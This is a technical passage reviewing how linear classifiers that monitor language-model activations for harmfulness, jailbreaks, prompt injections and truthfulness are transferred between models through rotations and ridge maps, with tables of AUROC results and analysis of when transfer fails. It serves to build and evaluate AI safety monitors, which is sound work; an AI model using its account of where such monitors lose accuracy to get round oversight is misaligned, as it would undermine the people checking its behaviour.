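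As a control, Sadeghi and Becker fitted Procrustes rotations on the same neutral texts. The two rules give the same vector under a rotation. In ten of the twelve tests, the rotated classifiers kept 80% to 95%, about as much as those moved through the ridge maps. The two sentiment classifiers moved into Gemma kept only 57% and 76% after rotation, compared with 86% and 91% through the ridge maps. Gemma's activations may be stretched in a way that a rotation cannot undo. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotations, so the control doesn't show whether a single rotated vector would work for both classifying and steering.

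## What a few hundred pairs can determine, with and without labels

A few hundred pairs leave most of a full affine map undetermined, so the map's output for a new prompt depends on the texts used to fit it and on whether the fit also used their concept labels.

An unlabelled fit uses texts that nobody sorted by concept, such as the 600 reading-comprehension sentences of Alpman and Altun. A fit on selected texts uses texts from a dataset built around the concept, such as half harmful and half harmless prompts, but still only matches activations. For a label-fitted map, the experimenter adjusts M and c until the source classifier, applied after the map, correctly classifies labelled target texts.

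### A map fitted to labels can learn the concept afresh

Suppose a label-fitted map lets a harmfulness classifier reach an AUROC of 0.95 on the target model. Two models with unrelated coordinates could produce the same result, for these reasons:

1. Whatever the map, the transferred classifier is a linear classifier on the target's activations, with weights Mᵀw and offset b + w·c.
2. The labels constrain the map only through those weights and that offset, because a label says which score is right and nothing about the rest of the activation.
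3. An unrestricted map can produce any weights at all. For any desired weights v, the matrix M = wvᵀ/|w|² gives Mᵀw = v.
4. If the target encodes the concept linearly, a native classifier trained on the same labels finds good weights v.

Adjusting an unrestricted map until the labels come out right is therefore equivalent to training a native classifier. The source classifier contributes nothing, so random weights would work as well. The equivalence is exact with a penalty α on M's squared entries. The smallest matrix that produces v has squared entries adding up to |v|²/|w|², so the fit minimises the label error plus (α/|w|²)|v|², just as an ordinary penalised classifier does.

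Using a map with fewer parameters doesn't solve this. Scaling each coordinate separately takes only 4,096 factors, but if no wᵢ is zero, the factors vᵢ/wᵢ turn w into any chosen v. A rotation can turn w to any direction, and even a rank-1 correction can add any vector to it. Of the maps described earlier, only the shift doesn't change the direction of w. To limit how closely the map can fit to the labels, an experimenter has to choose a few directions for the correction beforehand and use the labels only to set its size along each one.

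A label-fitted map can still transfer information from the source classifier if the fit starts from a good map M₀ and penalises departures from it. This amounts to training a native classifier with a penalty on the distance between its weights and the transferred weights M₀ᵀw. The transferred classifier is then a first guess whose influence fades as labels accumulate.

### Selected texts can have a similar effect

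Keeping labels out of the objective removes only part of the problem. Rotations and ridge maps both depend on the matrix C, the sum of the products of paired, centred activations. If the anchor texts fall into two classes of n₁ and n₀ texts, with N texts in all, C splits exactly into two parts:

C = (n₁n₀/N) δ_S δ_Tᵀ + W

Here δ_S and δ_T are the differences between the class averages in the source and target models. W adds up the products of each text's deviations from its own class averages.

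The part with δ_S and δ_T contains only class averages. A rotation fitted on that part alone would turn the source classifier into the target's own mean-difference classifier, and a ridge map would turn it into a covariance-adjusted version of that classifier. In both cases, w affects the result only through the sign of w·δ_S, which shows whether the source classifier scores the positive class higher on average.

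In the earlier four-text example, C has rows (0, 32) and (−4, 0). The 32 comes from the averages of the harmful and harmless texts, and the −4 comes from W. Without W, the harmfulness classifier would still transfer perfectly, but the classifier that separates questions from statements would receive weights of zero.

This is no drawback for someone who only wants a working monitor. The source model has in effect labelled the texts for the target model, so no person had to. But success on selected texts is weak evidence of a general linear relation between the models, and a second classifier may not work when transferred through the same map. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found in their steering experiments that harmfulness vectors usually lost much of their effect when the map was fitted on texts about another concept.

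### Controls that separate learning from transfer

The most direct control is to transfer a classifier for a concept that was not used to choose the anchor texts. Lee and Kondor did this by transferring classifiers from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the anchor texts. The entries are AUROCs.

| Anchor texts | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 movie reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
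| Chat messages from a toxicity dataset | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
| All datasets together, 21,000 texts | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

The movie reviews come from a sentiment dataset, so they differ from one another mainly in sentiment, the property that transferred. A test on sentiment alone would have made the map fitted on these reviews look nearly perfect. The map fitted on chat messages is better evidence of shared structure, because it preserved most of a sentiment classifier's performance even though the messages weren't chosen for their sentiment.

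A second control replaces the target with an untrained network, whose activations still depend on the words of a text but which has learned no concepts. Lee and Kondor used a randomly initialised copy of Qwen2.5-7B, on which the transferred classifiers scored 0.51 to 0.58 on four of the five concepts and 0.632 on the fifth, general harmfulness. The general harmfulness classifier scored 0.773 on Mistral-7B, so wording alone could account for about half of that score's margin above chance.

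Shuffling the pairs tests whether a fit relies on matching texts. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted ridge maps from five language models to four smaller ones, in all 20 combinations, using activations at the last token of each question. They measured R², the share of the variance in held-out activations that the map explains. Predicting the average every time gives an R² of 0, and worse predictions give negative values. Correct pairs gave a mean R² of 0.34 on the factual questions of TruthfulQA and 0.26 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, while shuffled pairs gave −0.27 and −0.22.

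A full shuffle also destroys the link between class averages, so it can't show whether a map fitted on selected texts used anything beyond that link. Shuffling only among texts with the same label can show this, because it keeps the class-average part of C and, on average, removes W. If the transferred classifier works as well after this shuffle, the map learned the concept from the class averages.

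The most important baseline for choosing between alignment and retraining is a classifier trained on the target model's own activations with the same labels. If it performs as well as the transferred classifier, the labels were enough and the source classifier added nothing.

### Maps fitted on a task's own texts

The main classification experiment in *Ventriloquist LLMs* has no such native baseline. It uses five embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and others, each of which turns a whole text into one vector. For each task, it trains a linear classifier on one model's vectors and the labels, then fits an affine map from a second model's vectors to the first model's on the same training texts. The paper calls these maps "task-supervised", but only the classifier was trained on the labels, so the task affected the maps only through the choice of texts.

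On six of the seven tasks, which included topics, question types and sentiment, moving the classifier usually reduced its accuracy only slightly. In 29 of 30 comparisons, its accuracy was at most 3.3 percentage points below its accuracy on its own model. The exception fell from 97.0% to 91.2% on question types. Losses were larger on MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier from the Mistral-based model dropped from 87.9% to 78.5%, and one from Cohere's model dropped from 65.0% to 56.8%. The size of the loss for OpenAI's model is unclear because the results list its own accuracy on MNLI as 87.9% in one row and 59.1% in another.

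The classifier's confidence transferred less reliably. The experiment used confidence to distinguish the task's texts from those of another dataset, and the AUROC changed by between −0.28 and +0.31 after the transfer. The paper's conclusion that alignment largely preserves the classifier's confidence structure holds for news and encyclopedia topics but not for question types or MNLI. Such changes could affect a monitor with a fixed threshold even where accuracy barely changed.

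A second experiment tested more fairly what a few task texts add. It fitted the maps on Wikipedia and film reviews, either alone or with 64 or 128 task texts, and compared the transferred classifiers with ones trained on only 64 or 128 labelled examples. The table shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers transferred from the Mistral-based model to Qwen's embedding model.

| Task (chance level) | Trained on 64 labels | Trained on 128 labels | Map from unrelated text | Plus 64 task texts | Plus 128 task texts | Classifier with all labels |
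|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (17%) | 59.4 | 82.2 | 65.6 | 83.8 | 87.4 | 96.6 |
| Sentence inference (33%) | 57.6 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 77.6 |
| Encyclopedia topics (7%) | 72.9 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| News topics (25%) | 84.4 | 86.5 | 71.4 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 |

Across twelve combinations of task and model pair, the classifier moved with a map fitted on unrelated text beat the classifier trained on 64 labels in eight and the one trained on 128 labels in two. When task texts were added to fit the map, the moved classifier beat the small classifier trained on the same number of examples every time. The comparison favours the moved classifier, which had been trained on the full labelled set on its original model. A developer who has a good classifier for an old model and only a few texts for the new one would have the same advantage. The map never used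 those texts' labels, so 64 unlabelled prompts would have worked equally well.

These maps connect the models' final outputs. In the same work, maps between two chat models at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network produced no correct answers when the other model's readout decoded their output. Most classifiers take their input from those depths. But as with stitching, generating text requires far more of a map than producing a single score does.

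### Six models and 600 unlabelled sentences

Alpman and Altun tested the unlabelled case at middle layers and on a larger scale. Their models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two versions of Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, with widths from 2,560 to 4,096. They used each model as a source for each of the others, which gave 30 ordered pairs. They drew the 600 anchor sentences from the SQuAD dataset, in three random samples. Their main procedure used a Procrustes rotation to transfer a mean-difference classifier from one model to another.

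SQuAD sentences don't divide into harmful and harmless ones, so the class-average part of C is close to zero and the transfer has to come from W. Good results with them are therefore stronger evidence that the models share structure than good results with selected texts.

The four main tasks were to separate harmful from benign prompts in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, unsafe from safe prompts in XSTest, true from false answers in TruthfulQA, and hard from easy problems in MATH-500. The training prompts for the XSTest task came from a different dataset, JailbreakBench. Alpman and Altun also estimated how many labelled target examples a native classifier needs to match the transferred one. They trained native classifiers on small numbers of labelled examples, with 20 random draws for each number, kept the best type of native classifier, and interpolated between the results. They did this twice,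 and the AUROCs below come from the second run.

| Task | Native, 4 labels | Native, 16 labels | Native, 64 labels | Transferred | Equivalent labels, first run | Equivalent labels, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 | At most 4 | 6 |
| hh-rlhf | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 19 | 28 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.693 | 0.817 | 0.881 | 0.802 | 21 | 13 |
| MATH-500 | 0.615 | 0.724 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 57 | 53 |

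A transfer can work well and still have a low label equivalent. On XSTest the transferred classifier scored 0.970, but a native classifier reaches 0.966 with only four labelled examples, so the transfer saves few labels. On MATH-500 the transferred classifier scored much lower but was worth more than 50 labels, because native classifiers learn that distinction slowly. Label equivalents also differ between runs because the native curves are nearly flat in places. On hh-rlhf, going from 16 to 64 labels raises the AUROC by only 0.006, so a tiny change in the transferred score shifts the equivalent by many labels.

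Averaging the classifiers transferred from several other model families raised the first-run equivalents to 6 labels on XSTest, 27 on TruthfulQA and more than 64 on the other two tasks. Even so, a native classifier trained on about a hundred labeled prompts will usually do at least as well on these tasks.

Alpman and Altun also combined the two sources of information by training native classifiers on a few target labels and using the penalty described above to keep them close to the averaged transferred direction. Before running the test, they required the combination to beat both the native and the transferred classifier by at least 0.01, with 16 labels or fewer, on three of the four tasks. It did so only on TruthfulQA, where 16 labels gave 0.834, compared with 0.817 for the native classifier and 0.822 for the transferred one. On XSTest, adding 64 labels lowered the AUROC from 0.977 to 0.968.

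Lee and Kondor obtained much larger savings. They compared transferred classifiers with native ones trained on 25 and 500 target labels, and with transferred ones adapted using 25 labels.

| Target and concept | Transferred, no target labels | Adapted with 25 labels | Native, 25 labels | Native, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, toxicity | 0.952 | 0.906 | 0.705 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, sentiment | 0.966 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.958 |
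| Mistral-7B, toxicity | 0.926 | 0.877 | 0.685 | 0.912 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.846 | 0.975 |

By this measure, aligned transfer was worth more than 500 labels in three of four cases. But only about 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity dataset are toxic. A sample of 500 contains roughly 38 toxic messages and a sample of 25 contains about two, so a native classifier has very little to learn from. A balanced sample or a mean-difference classifier would probably narrow the gap. The comparison also leaves out jailbreaking, on which the classifier transferred to Mistral scored only 0.669. In all four cases the 25 labels made the transferred classifier worse, evidently because so few labels add more noise than information to a direction already learned from thousands of source labels.

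### Which texts to run through both models

The choice of text can matter more than the amount. Alpman and Altun showed this with a classifier for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. They trained it on one public dataset and tested it on another, deepset. The table gives the transferred mean-difference classifier's AUROC on deepset and its average AUROC over the four main tasks.

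| Anchor texts | Four main tasks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| 600 SQuAD sentences | 0.878 | 0.781 |
| 5,000 SQuAD sentences | 0.888 | 0.849 |
| 600 pieces of code | 0.881 | 0.792 |
| 600 dialogue texts | 0.866 | 0.884 |
| 600 texts in ten languages | 0.878 | 0.899 |
| 600 mixed texts | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| Up to 600 unlabelled texts from the task's domain | 0.902 | 0.914 |

The mixed set contained equal parts of SQuAD prose, code, dialogue and non-English text. It made almost no difference on the four main tasks but raised the score on prompt injections by about 0.1. In a separate run, 20,000 SQuAD sentences reached only 0.870 on prompt injections, less than the 600 mixed texts did, because more sentences of the same kind mostly repeat directions that the first 600 covered. Dialogue alone helped with prompt injections but lowered TruthfulQA from 0.806 to 0.778, which the mixture did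 not do.

Unlabelled texts from the task's own domain worked best as anchors. Most of the gain on the main tasks came from TruthfulQA, where the score rose to 0.857. Part of that rise came from the format, because the TruthfulQA anchor texts used the same question-and-answer template as the test. On prompt injections, the advantage over the mixed texts was within the margin of error.

With texts from the domain, the source classifier's scores can also serve as labels. Score distillation regresses those scores directly on the target's activations. It averaged 0.903 with texts from the domain, level with the rotation, but 0.850 with SQuAD texts, compared with 0.878 for the rotation. On SQuAD sentences, a harmfulness score varies for reasons that have little to do with harm, so the regression learns mostly irrelevant variation. The rotation is less affected because it aligns the full activations.

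Armstrong and colleagues report a larger effect of domain. When they fitted maps on 200 TruthfulQA questions and applied them to GSM8K, the mean R² fell to −3.83. In the opposite direction it fell to −1.73, and both collapses occurred in all 20 pairings. They conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces.

The evidence doesn't establish this, because R² also counts errors in the average. If a map misplaces the average activation of the new domain by twice the texts' typical distance from it, R² falls by 4. But this error shifts all of a classifier's scores in that domain equally, so its AUROC there stays the same. The movie-review test above is better evidence that domain matters for classifiers, because it measured AUROC.

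### Why 600 pairs were enough in one study and 5,000 were too few in another

Lee and Kondor needed many more pairs than Alpman and Altun. They moved classifiers for five concepts from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B, and the mean AUROC rose from 0.763 with about 5,000 pairs to 0.873 with 76,000. With Qwen2.5-3B as the target, the mean AUROC changed as follows:

| Pairs | 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 76,000 |
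|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares map | 0.734 | 0.729 | 0.755 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Rotation | 0.679 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.751 | 0.744 |

The largest set's 76,000 pairs came from only about 21,000 different texts, because some datasets entered the set once for each concept. Removing the duplicates raised the mean AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 on each of three target models.

The fitting procedure is probably the main cause of the slow start. Lee and Kondor used a ridge penalty of only 0.0001 and got results identical to ordinary least squares. Without an effective penalty, the fit is worst when the number of pairs is close to the width of the target model. It can then reproduce nearly every anchor activation, including the noise, but only with very large coefficients in directions where the texts hardly vary.

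A standard result for least squares shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the target's activations are Gaussian and equally spread over all d directions. The noise in n training pairs then adds an error to each new prediction of

d/(n − d − 1) if n is larger than d + 1, and n/(d − n − 1) if n is smaller than d − 1

times the variance of the noise. Qwen2.5-14B has a width of 5,120. With 5,000 pairs the added error is 42 times the noise variance, and with 21,000 different texts it is 0.32 times. Real activations are far from equally spread, so the true figures will differ, but the peak near n = d is a general feature of unpenalised fits. With only a few hundred pairs the noise does less harm, but the fit then has no information about most directions.

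Alpman and Altun avoided the peak by using rotations, which can't have large coefficients, and ridge maps, whose penalty they chose by testing on held-out sentences. The ridge maps averaged 0.846 on the four main tasks with the same 600 sentences, so a full affine map doesn't need tens of thousands of pairs if the penalty suits the data.

But the rotation alone can't explain the difference, because rotations in Lee and Kondor's test stayed near 0.75 no matter how many pairs they used. The type of classifier is a likely second cause. Lee and Kondor used logistic regression, which gives weight to low-variance directions that two models seldom share. When Alpman and Altun transferred logistic regression classifiers with their 600-sentence rotations, the average fell from 0.878 to 0.820.

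The averages also come from different tasks. On the source model, Lee and Kondor's five classifiers averaged 0.921, with only 0.791 for harmful content, so 0.873 was already close to the most one could expect. The two studies share no models either, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed. At least for mean-difference classifiers moved by rotation, the number of pairs mattered little on the main tasks. Increasing the number of SQuAD sentences from 600 to 20,000 raised the average only from 0.882 to 0.891.

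## Why a closer fit does not give a better classifier

Experimenters without labels from the target model usually choose a map by its fit, meaning how closely the mapped activations match the source model's own. They measure fit by R² or by the average cosine between mapped and actual activations, on held-out texts of the same kind as the anchors. Users of a classifier want good transfer, meaning a high AUROC when the moved classifier scores labelled texts in the target model. A map's fit can improve while its transfer gets worse. R² adds up errors over all directions, and the directions in which the anchor texts vary most dominate the sum, whereas AUROC depends on a single direction and on texts about the concept.

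### An example in two coordinates

Suppose a source model and a target model have identical first coordinates, and the target's second coordinate equals the source's plus independent noise of variance 3. In neutral text, the source's two coordinates have variances of 16 and 1.

The best rotation for this text is the identity, which leaves the noise in place. Its squared error averages 3 out of a total variance of 17, so R² is 0.82. Least squares also leaves the first coordinate unchanged, but it multiplies the second by 1/4 because the signal accounts for only a quarter of the target's variance there. This reduces the error to 0.75 and raises R² to 0.96.

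Texts about harm vary more along the second coordinate than neutral texts do. Suppose the averages of harmful and harmless texts differ by 2 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, and each class has a standard deviation of 2 along both coordinates in the target. The source's mean-difference classifier then has weights proportional to (1, 2).

| Map | R² on neutral text | Weights in the target | Distance between class averages | Spread of scores | Separation | AUROC |
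|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.82 | (1, 2) | 10 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| Least squares | 0.96 | (1, 0.5) | 4 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.90 |

Shrinking the second coordinate brings the mapped activations closer to the source's in neutral text, where that coordinate is mostly noise. But in texts about harm, the second coordinate separates the classes better than the first, and the same shrinkage removes most of that advantage.

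### Six kinds of map compared

Alpman and Altun found this pattern in real models, using their 30 model pairs and four main tasks. They compared the rotation with five maps that are more flexible. One was a whitened rotation, which rescales the activations to vary equally in all directions before rotating them. The others were a ridge map, a neural network trained from scratch, a rotation with a small network added to correct its errors, and kernel ridge regression, which predicts a source activation from the target activation's similarity to the anchor texts. The table covers the maps they fitted on up to 20,000 SQuAD sentences and used to transfer mean-difference classifiers.

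| Map | R² with 20,000 sentences | Cosine with 20,000 sentences | AUROC with 600 | AUROC with 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with one scale factor | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus network | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Ridge | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 |

The rotation has the worst fit in the table and the best AUROC. Without the scale factor, its R² would be only 0.23. Scale accounts for about two fifths of the gap in fit between the rotation and the best-fitting map, and the rest is a real difference in fit. The part due to scale is harmless because a common scale cannot affect AUROC. The whitened rotation, tested only with 600 sentences, had a higher cosine than the plain rotation (0.68 versus 0.60) but a lower AUROC (0.851 versus 0.878 in the same run).

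With 33 times as many sentences, the ridge map's R² rose from 0.52 to 0.66 but its AUROC rose by less than 0.004, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. The rotation's fit and AUROC both improved over the same range. A better fit can therefore still indicate a better classifier when the kind of map stays the same, but it is misleading when comparing different kinds of map.

The differences in AUROC are modest on most tasks. In the main comparison, with 600 sentences, ridge scored 0.06 lower than the rotation on TruthfulQA and 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the other three. The gap was wider on the deepset prompt injections, which resemble SQuAD sentences least, with ridge at 0.67 and the rotation at 0.78. With 20,000 sentences, ridge scored 0.82 and the rotation 0.87.

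A closer fit also did not give better results in the text-matching task of *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, which uses no classifiers. For all 36 pairs of languages, the affine map between the models' final layers had lower squared error than the rotation, but the rotation found the matching text in the other language more often, by 11 percentage points on average. The search compares angles, which a rotation preserves.

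### How ridge shrinks part of the concept

Alpman and Altun trace the loss to uneven shrinkage. Their account has four steps:

1. Neutral text varies mostly in a few directions. When they sorted the principal directions of 20,000 SQuAD sentences by variance, the top quarter held 97.3% of it.
2. A map that minimises squared error on this text therefore gains little from getting the remaining directions right. The ridge penalty multiplied the top quarter by 0.88 on average and the bottom quarter by 0.12, which is 7.1 times more shrinkage.
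3. Concepts are not confined to the top quarter. It leaves out 19.6% of the squared length of the native TruthfulQA direction and 39.6% of that of the MATH-500 direction.
4. After the ridge map, the classifier gives too little weight to this part of the concept. A rotation can't do this, because it preserves lengths in every direction the anchors cover.

To test the account in the target model, they measured the cosine between the moved classifier's direction and the native mean difference. For the nonlinear maps, which have no single direction, they used the average gradient of the score instead. They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the scores, which is another name for the separation between the classes.

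| Map | Cosine, 600 sentences | Cosine, 20,000 | Signal-to-noise, 600 | Signal-to-noise, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.284 | 0.434 | 2.05 | 2.17 |
| Rotation plus network | 0.141 | 0.125 | 1.86 | 2.03 |
| Neural network | 0.063 | 0.065 | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Ridge | 0.123 | 0.086 | 1.74 | 1.96 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.139 | 0.141 | 1.64 | 1.99 |

The rotation leads in every column, as predicted before the run, but the two measures support the explanation less strongly than this suggests. With 20,000 sentences, the signal-to-noise ratio was 10% lower for ridge than for the rotation. That ratio largely determines AUROC, so its drop is another form of the same result and doesn't explain it.

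The cosines differ far more, by a factor of five between ridge and the rotation, which is too large a gap for shrinkage alone to produce. In the worst case for MATH-500, a direction has 40% of its squared length in the bottom quarter. Multiplying that part by 0.12 and the rest by 0.88 still leaves a cosine of 0.84 with the original direction. The remaining difference probably comes from the ridge formula, which divides by the variance of the target's activations and so gives something closer to a covariance-adjusted classifier. Such classifiers differ in direction from the mean difference even when they work. The logistic regressions in this study had cosines of only 0.34 to 0.52 with their own model's mean difference. Using more sentences also lowered ridge's cosine, from 0.123 to 0.086, while raising its signal-to-noise ratio.

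Uneven shrinkage is therefore a plausible cause of the lower AUROC, and the larger loss on deepset is also consistent with this explanation. The cosines make the shrinkage look more harmful than it is.

### Good transfer at a cosine of 0.13

MATH-500 shows most clearly that the cosine can be a poor guide to accuracy. The mean-difference classifier moved by rotation had a cosine of about 0.13 with the target's native classifier, an angle of more than 80 degrees. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the moved classifier would keep 13% of the native separation and reach an AUROC of about 0.54. It reached 0.776, compared with 0.787 for the native classifier, a retention of about 95%.

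Part of the disagreement between the two models' directions is noise. Alpman and Altun split the 108 training problems in half and computed the mean difference on each half. Within one model, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.78. A further 30% of the agreement was lost because the 600 anchor sentences don't cover the whole space. Correcting for both losses raises the cosine between models from about 0.11 to only 0.21, so most of the gap is a real difference between the models' mean differences.

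Two nearly perpendicular classifiers can nevertheless work equally well if each picks up a different part of the concept. Suppose the class averages in the target differ by 1 along a direction with a spread of 1, and by 7.6 along a second direction with a spread of 8. The native mean-difference classifier has weights (1, 7.6), and its separation is

(1² + 7.6²) / √(1² × 1² + 7.6² × 8²) = 0.97

A moved classifier with weights (1, 0) gives the second direction no weight. Its separation is 1, slightly better than the native classifier's, although the cosine between their weight vectors is only 0.13. Alpman and Altun did not test whether this happens on MATH-500, but the example shows that comparing directions cannot replace a test on labelled examples. Similarly, Tsatsos's large rotation angles did not predict how well a classifier would work after direct transfer.

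### Why mean-difference classifiers usually move better

Choosing a classifier raises the same problem as choosing a map. A more flexible classifier fits the source model better, partly by using directions that don't transfer to the target model.

Suppose the class means differ by 1 along one direction, where the standard deviation is 1, and by 0.1 along another, where the standard deviation is 0.1. The covariance-adjusted classifier divides each difference by the variance, so its weights are (1, 10). The mean-difference classifier uses the differences themselves, so its weights are (1, 0.1). Suppose also that the first direction transfers perfectly to the target model, while the second maps to unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1.

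| Classifier | AUROC on the source | AUROC after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance-adjusted | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Mean-difference | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The adjusted classifier gains from the low-variance direction on the source, then multiplies irrelevant variation by 10 on the target.

Real models match less closely along directions with less variance. Alpman and Altun took the principal directions of the source model's within-class variation and checked how well the values along each direction matched across models on held-out texts. Directions with more variance matched better in all 120 combinations of task and model pair.

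They then varied the classifier continuously between the two types. With Σ for the within-class covariance matrix and s for the average variance per coordinate, the weights are

w(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γsI]⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

At γ = 1, the matrix is a multiple of the identity and w is the mean difference. As γ approaches 0, the classifier divides more fully by the variance. The table gives transferred AUROCs over the first 12 model pairs, with a logistic regression whose penalty was chosen by cross-validation on the source.

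| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 (mean difference) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| XSTest | 0.866 | 0.898 | 0.930 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.602 | 0.739 | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| MATH-500 | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.669 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

On every task, transfer kept improving until the classifier reached the mean difference. Over the whole range, retention rose from 28% to 86% on TruthfulQA and from 48% to 95% on MATH-500. The gain on XSTest matters more in practice than it appears from the AUROCs. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts, the moved mean-difference classifier caught 81% of unsafe prompts across all 30 pairs, compared with 51% for the moved logistic regression and 86% for a native mean-difference classifier.

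On TruthfulQA, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the AUROC on the model's own activations from 0.931 to 0.873 but raised the transferred AUROC from 0.813 to 0.824. Anyone who tunes a classifier on the source model will therefore choose a γ below the one that transfers best. The size of the gain is uncertain, though. At a layer halfway through the network, where TruthfulQA transferred much worse, the same increase in γ lowered the transferred AUROC slightly, from 0.672 to 0.667.

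Random error in the training data adds to the problem. Covariance-adjusted classifiers trained at γ = 0.3 on two halves of the same data in the same model had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for mean-difference classifiers. Much of what a covariance-adjusted classifier takes from low-variance directions is therefore specific to its training examples, even before it is transferred to another model.

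### Predictions that failed

Alpman and Altun recorded their predictions before running the tests, and some of the failures limit what one can conclude about causes.

The initial hypothesis was that logistic regressions transfer badly because they put weight outside the directions in which the anchor texts vary most. But the share of weight inside those directions did not correlate with retention on the main tasks (0.01, against a preset minimum of 0.50). Removing the weight outside them improved results on TruthfulQA by 0.066 but worsened them by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on MATH-500. The low-variance directions evidently contain useful information as well as noise, so removing them entirely is too crude a remedy.

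They also predicted that logistic regression would catch up with the mean difference as the source's training set grew, because more examples should reduce random error. Logistic regression didn't meet their criterion for catching up on any of the four tasks. On XSTest, the gap between the two methods grew from 0.034 with 50 training prompts to 0.064 with 200.

Follow-up tests suggested different reasons for different tasks. On TruthfulQA, with γ held at 0.1, increasing the number of training answers from 30 to 300 raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred one from 0.72 to 0.62, so the extra examples taught the classifier distinctions specific to the source model. On XSTest, much of the problem was unrelated to transfer. As the number of JailbreakBench training prompts grew, cross-validation selected weaker penalties, which lowered the logistic regression's AUROC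 on XSTest from 0.979 to 0.958 within a single model. The mean difference classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.980.

The pattern was less consistent on the 18 model pairs added later. The mean difference still transferred best on all four tasks, but scores rose steadily with γ on only two of them. On hh-rlhf, after correction for noise, the directions of different models agreed less at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.3, the opposite of the result on the first 12 pairs. The evidence that the mean difference transfers best is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single explanation of why it does.

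### Where the mean difference is the wrong choice

Prompt injections are the exception in the same study, with the moved logistic regression scoring higher than the moved mean difference. On deepset, they scored 0.835 and 0.781 with 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors, and 0.944 and 0.887 with mixed anchor texts. The logistic regression's lead depends partly on how its inputs are centred, since its score fell to 0.797 when Alpman and Altun subtracted the average of the anchor texts instead of that of the training texts.

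Logistic regression wins on deepset because it was the better classifier before the transfer, not because it loses less in the transfer. Its native classifier scored 0.944 on this task, compared with 0.889 for the other type. With SQuAD anchors, the two types kept similar shares of their native performance, 75% and 72%, and with mixed anchors both kept nearly all of it.

Gemma-3-12B is a more severe case. Sadeghi and Becker found that its mean difference hardly separates the classes even in Gemma itself. When they used the correct rule to move it into Llama or Qwen, it reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58. But their partly adjusted classifiers always kept at least 81% of the native AUROC above chance. For truthfulness, these classifiers used roughly the setting that corresponds to γ = 0.5 above, at which Alpman and Altun's classifiers kept only about 56%.

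The number of anchor texts probably explains part of this difference, since Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 and Alpman and Altun used 600. When Alpman and Altun increased theirs to 20,000 sentences, logistic regressions moved by rotation improved from 0.820 to 0.863 on average, while mean differences improved by only 0.009. The models, layers and prompt formats also differed. A user can check for the Gemma problem in advance by testing the mean difference on the source model, which requires only source labels. If it classifies badly there, no map will fix it.

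### When ridge does as well or better

Ridge maps sometimes do better than rotations. In Sadeghi and Becker's twelve tests, retention was higher with the rotation in seven, equal in two and higher with the ridge map in three, including both tests that moved a sentiment classifier into Gemma. Fit again predicted retention poorly. Retention was 88% for the ridge map with the worst fit to the concept texts (R² of 0.13), which moved a truthfulness classifier from Qwen into Gemma, and 91% for the one with the best fit (R² of 0.47), which moved a sentiment classifier from Gemma into Llama.

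Murphy and Brostow show that ridge with a heavy penalty is related to a rotation, but the two maps still differ. When the penalty is very large, the ridge matrix becomes proportional to C, the matrix from which the Procrustes procedure takes its rotation. The rotation sets all of C's singular values to 1, whereas ridge keeps their relative sizes and so gives more weight to the directions with the most shared variation. In one of their steering tests, cross-validation chose a penalty near this limit and the rotation kept 85% of the ridge map's effect, so the uneven weighting that hurt Alpman and Altun's classifiers helped in that test.

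Lee and Kondor's experiments show the clearest reversal. Least squares kept improving with more pairs, while the rotation levelled off. Their anchor texts came from the same datasets as the concepts. In the two-coordinate example, fitting least squares on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts instead of neutral ones changes the classifier's weights from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.88) and raises its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.93. The second coordinate now varies because of harmfulness, so suppressing it would increase the fitting error.

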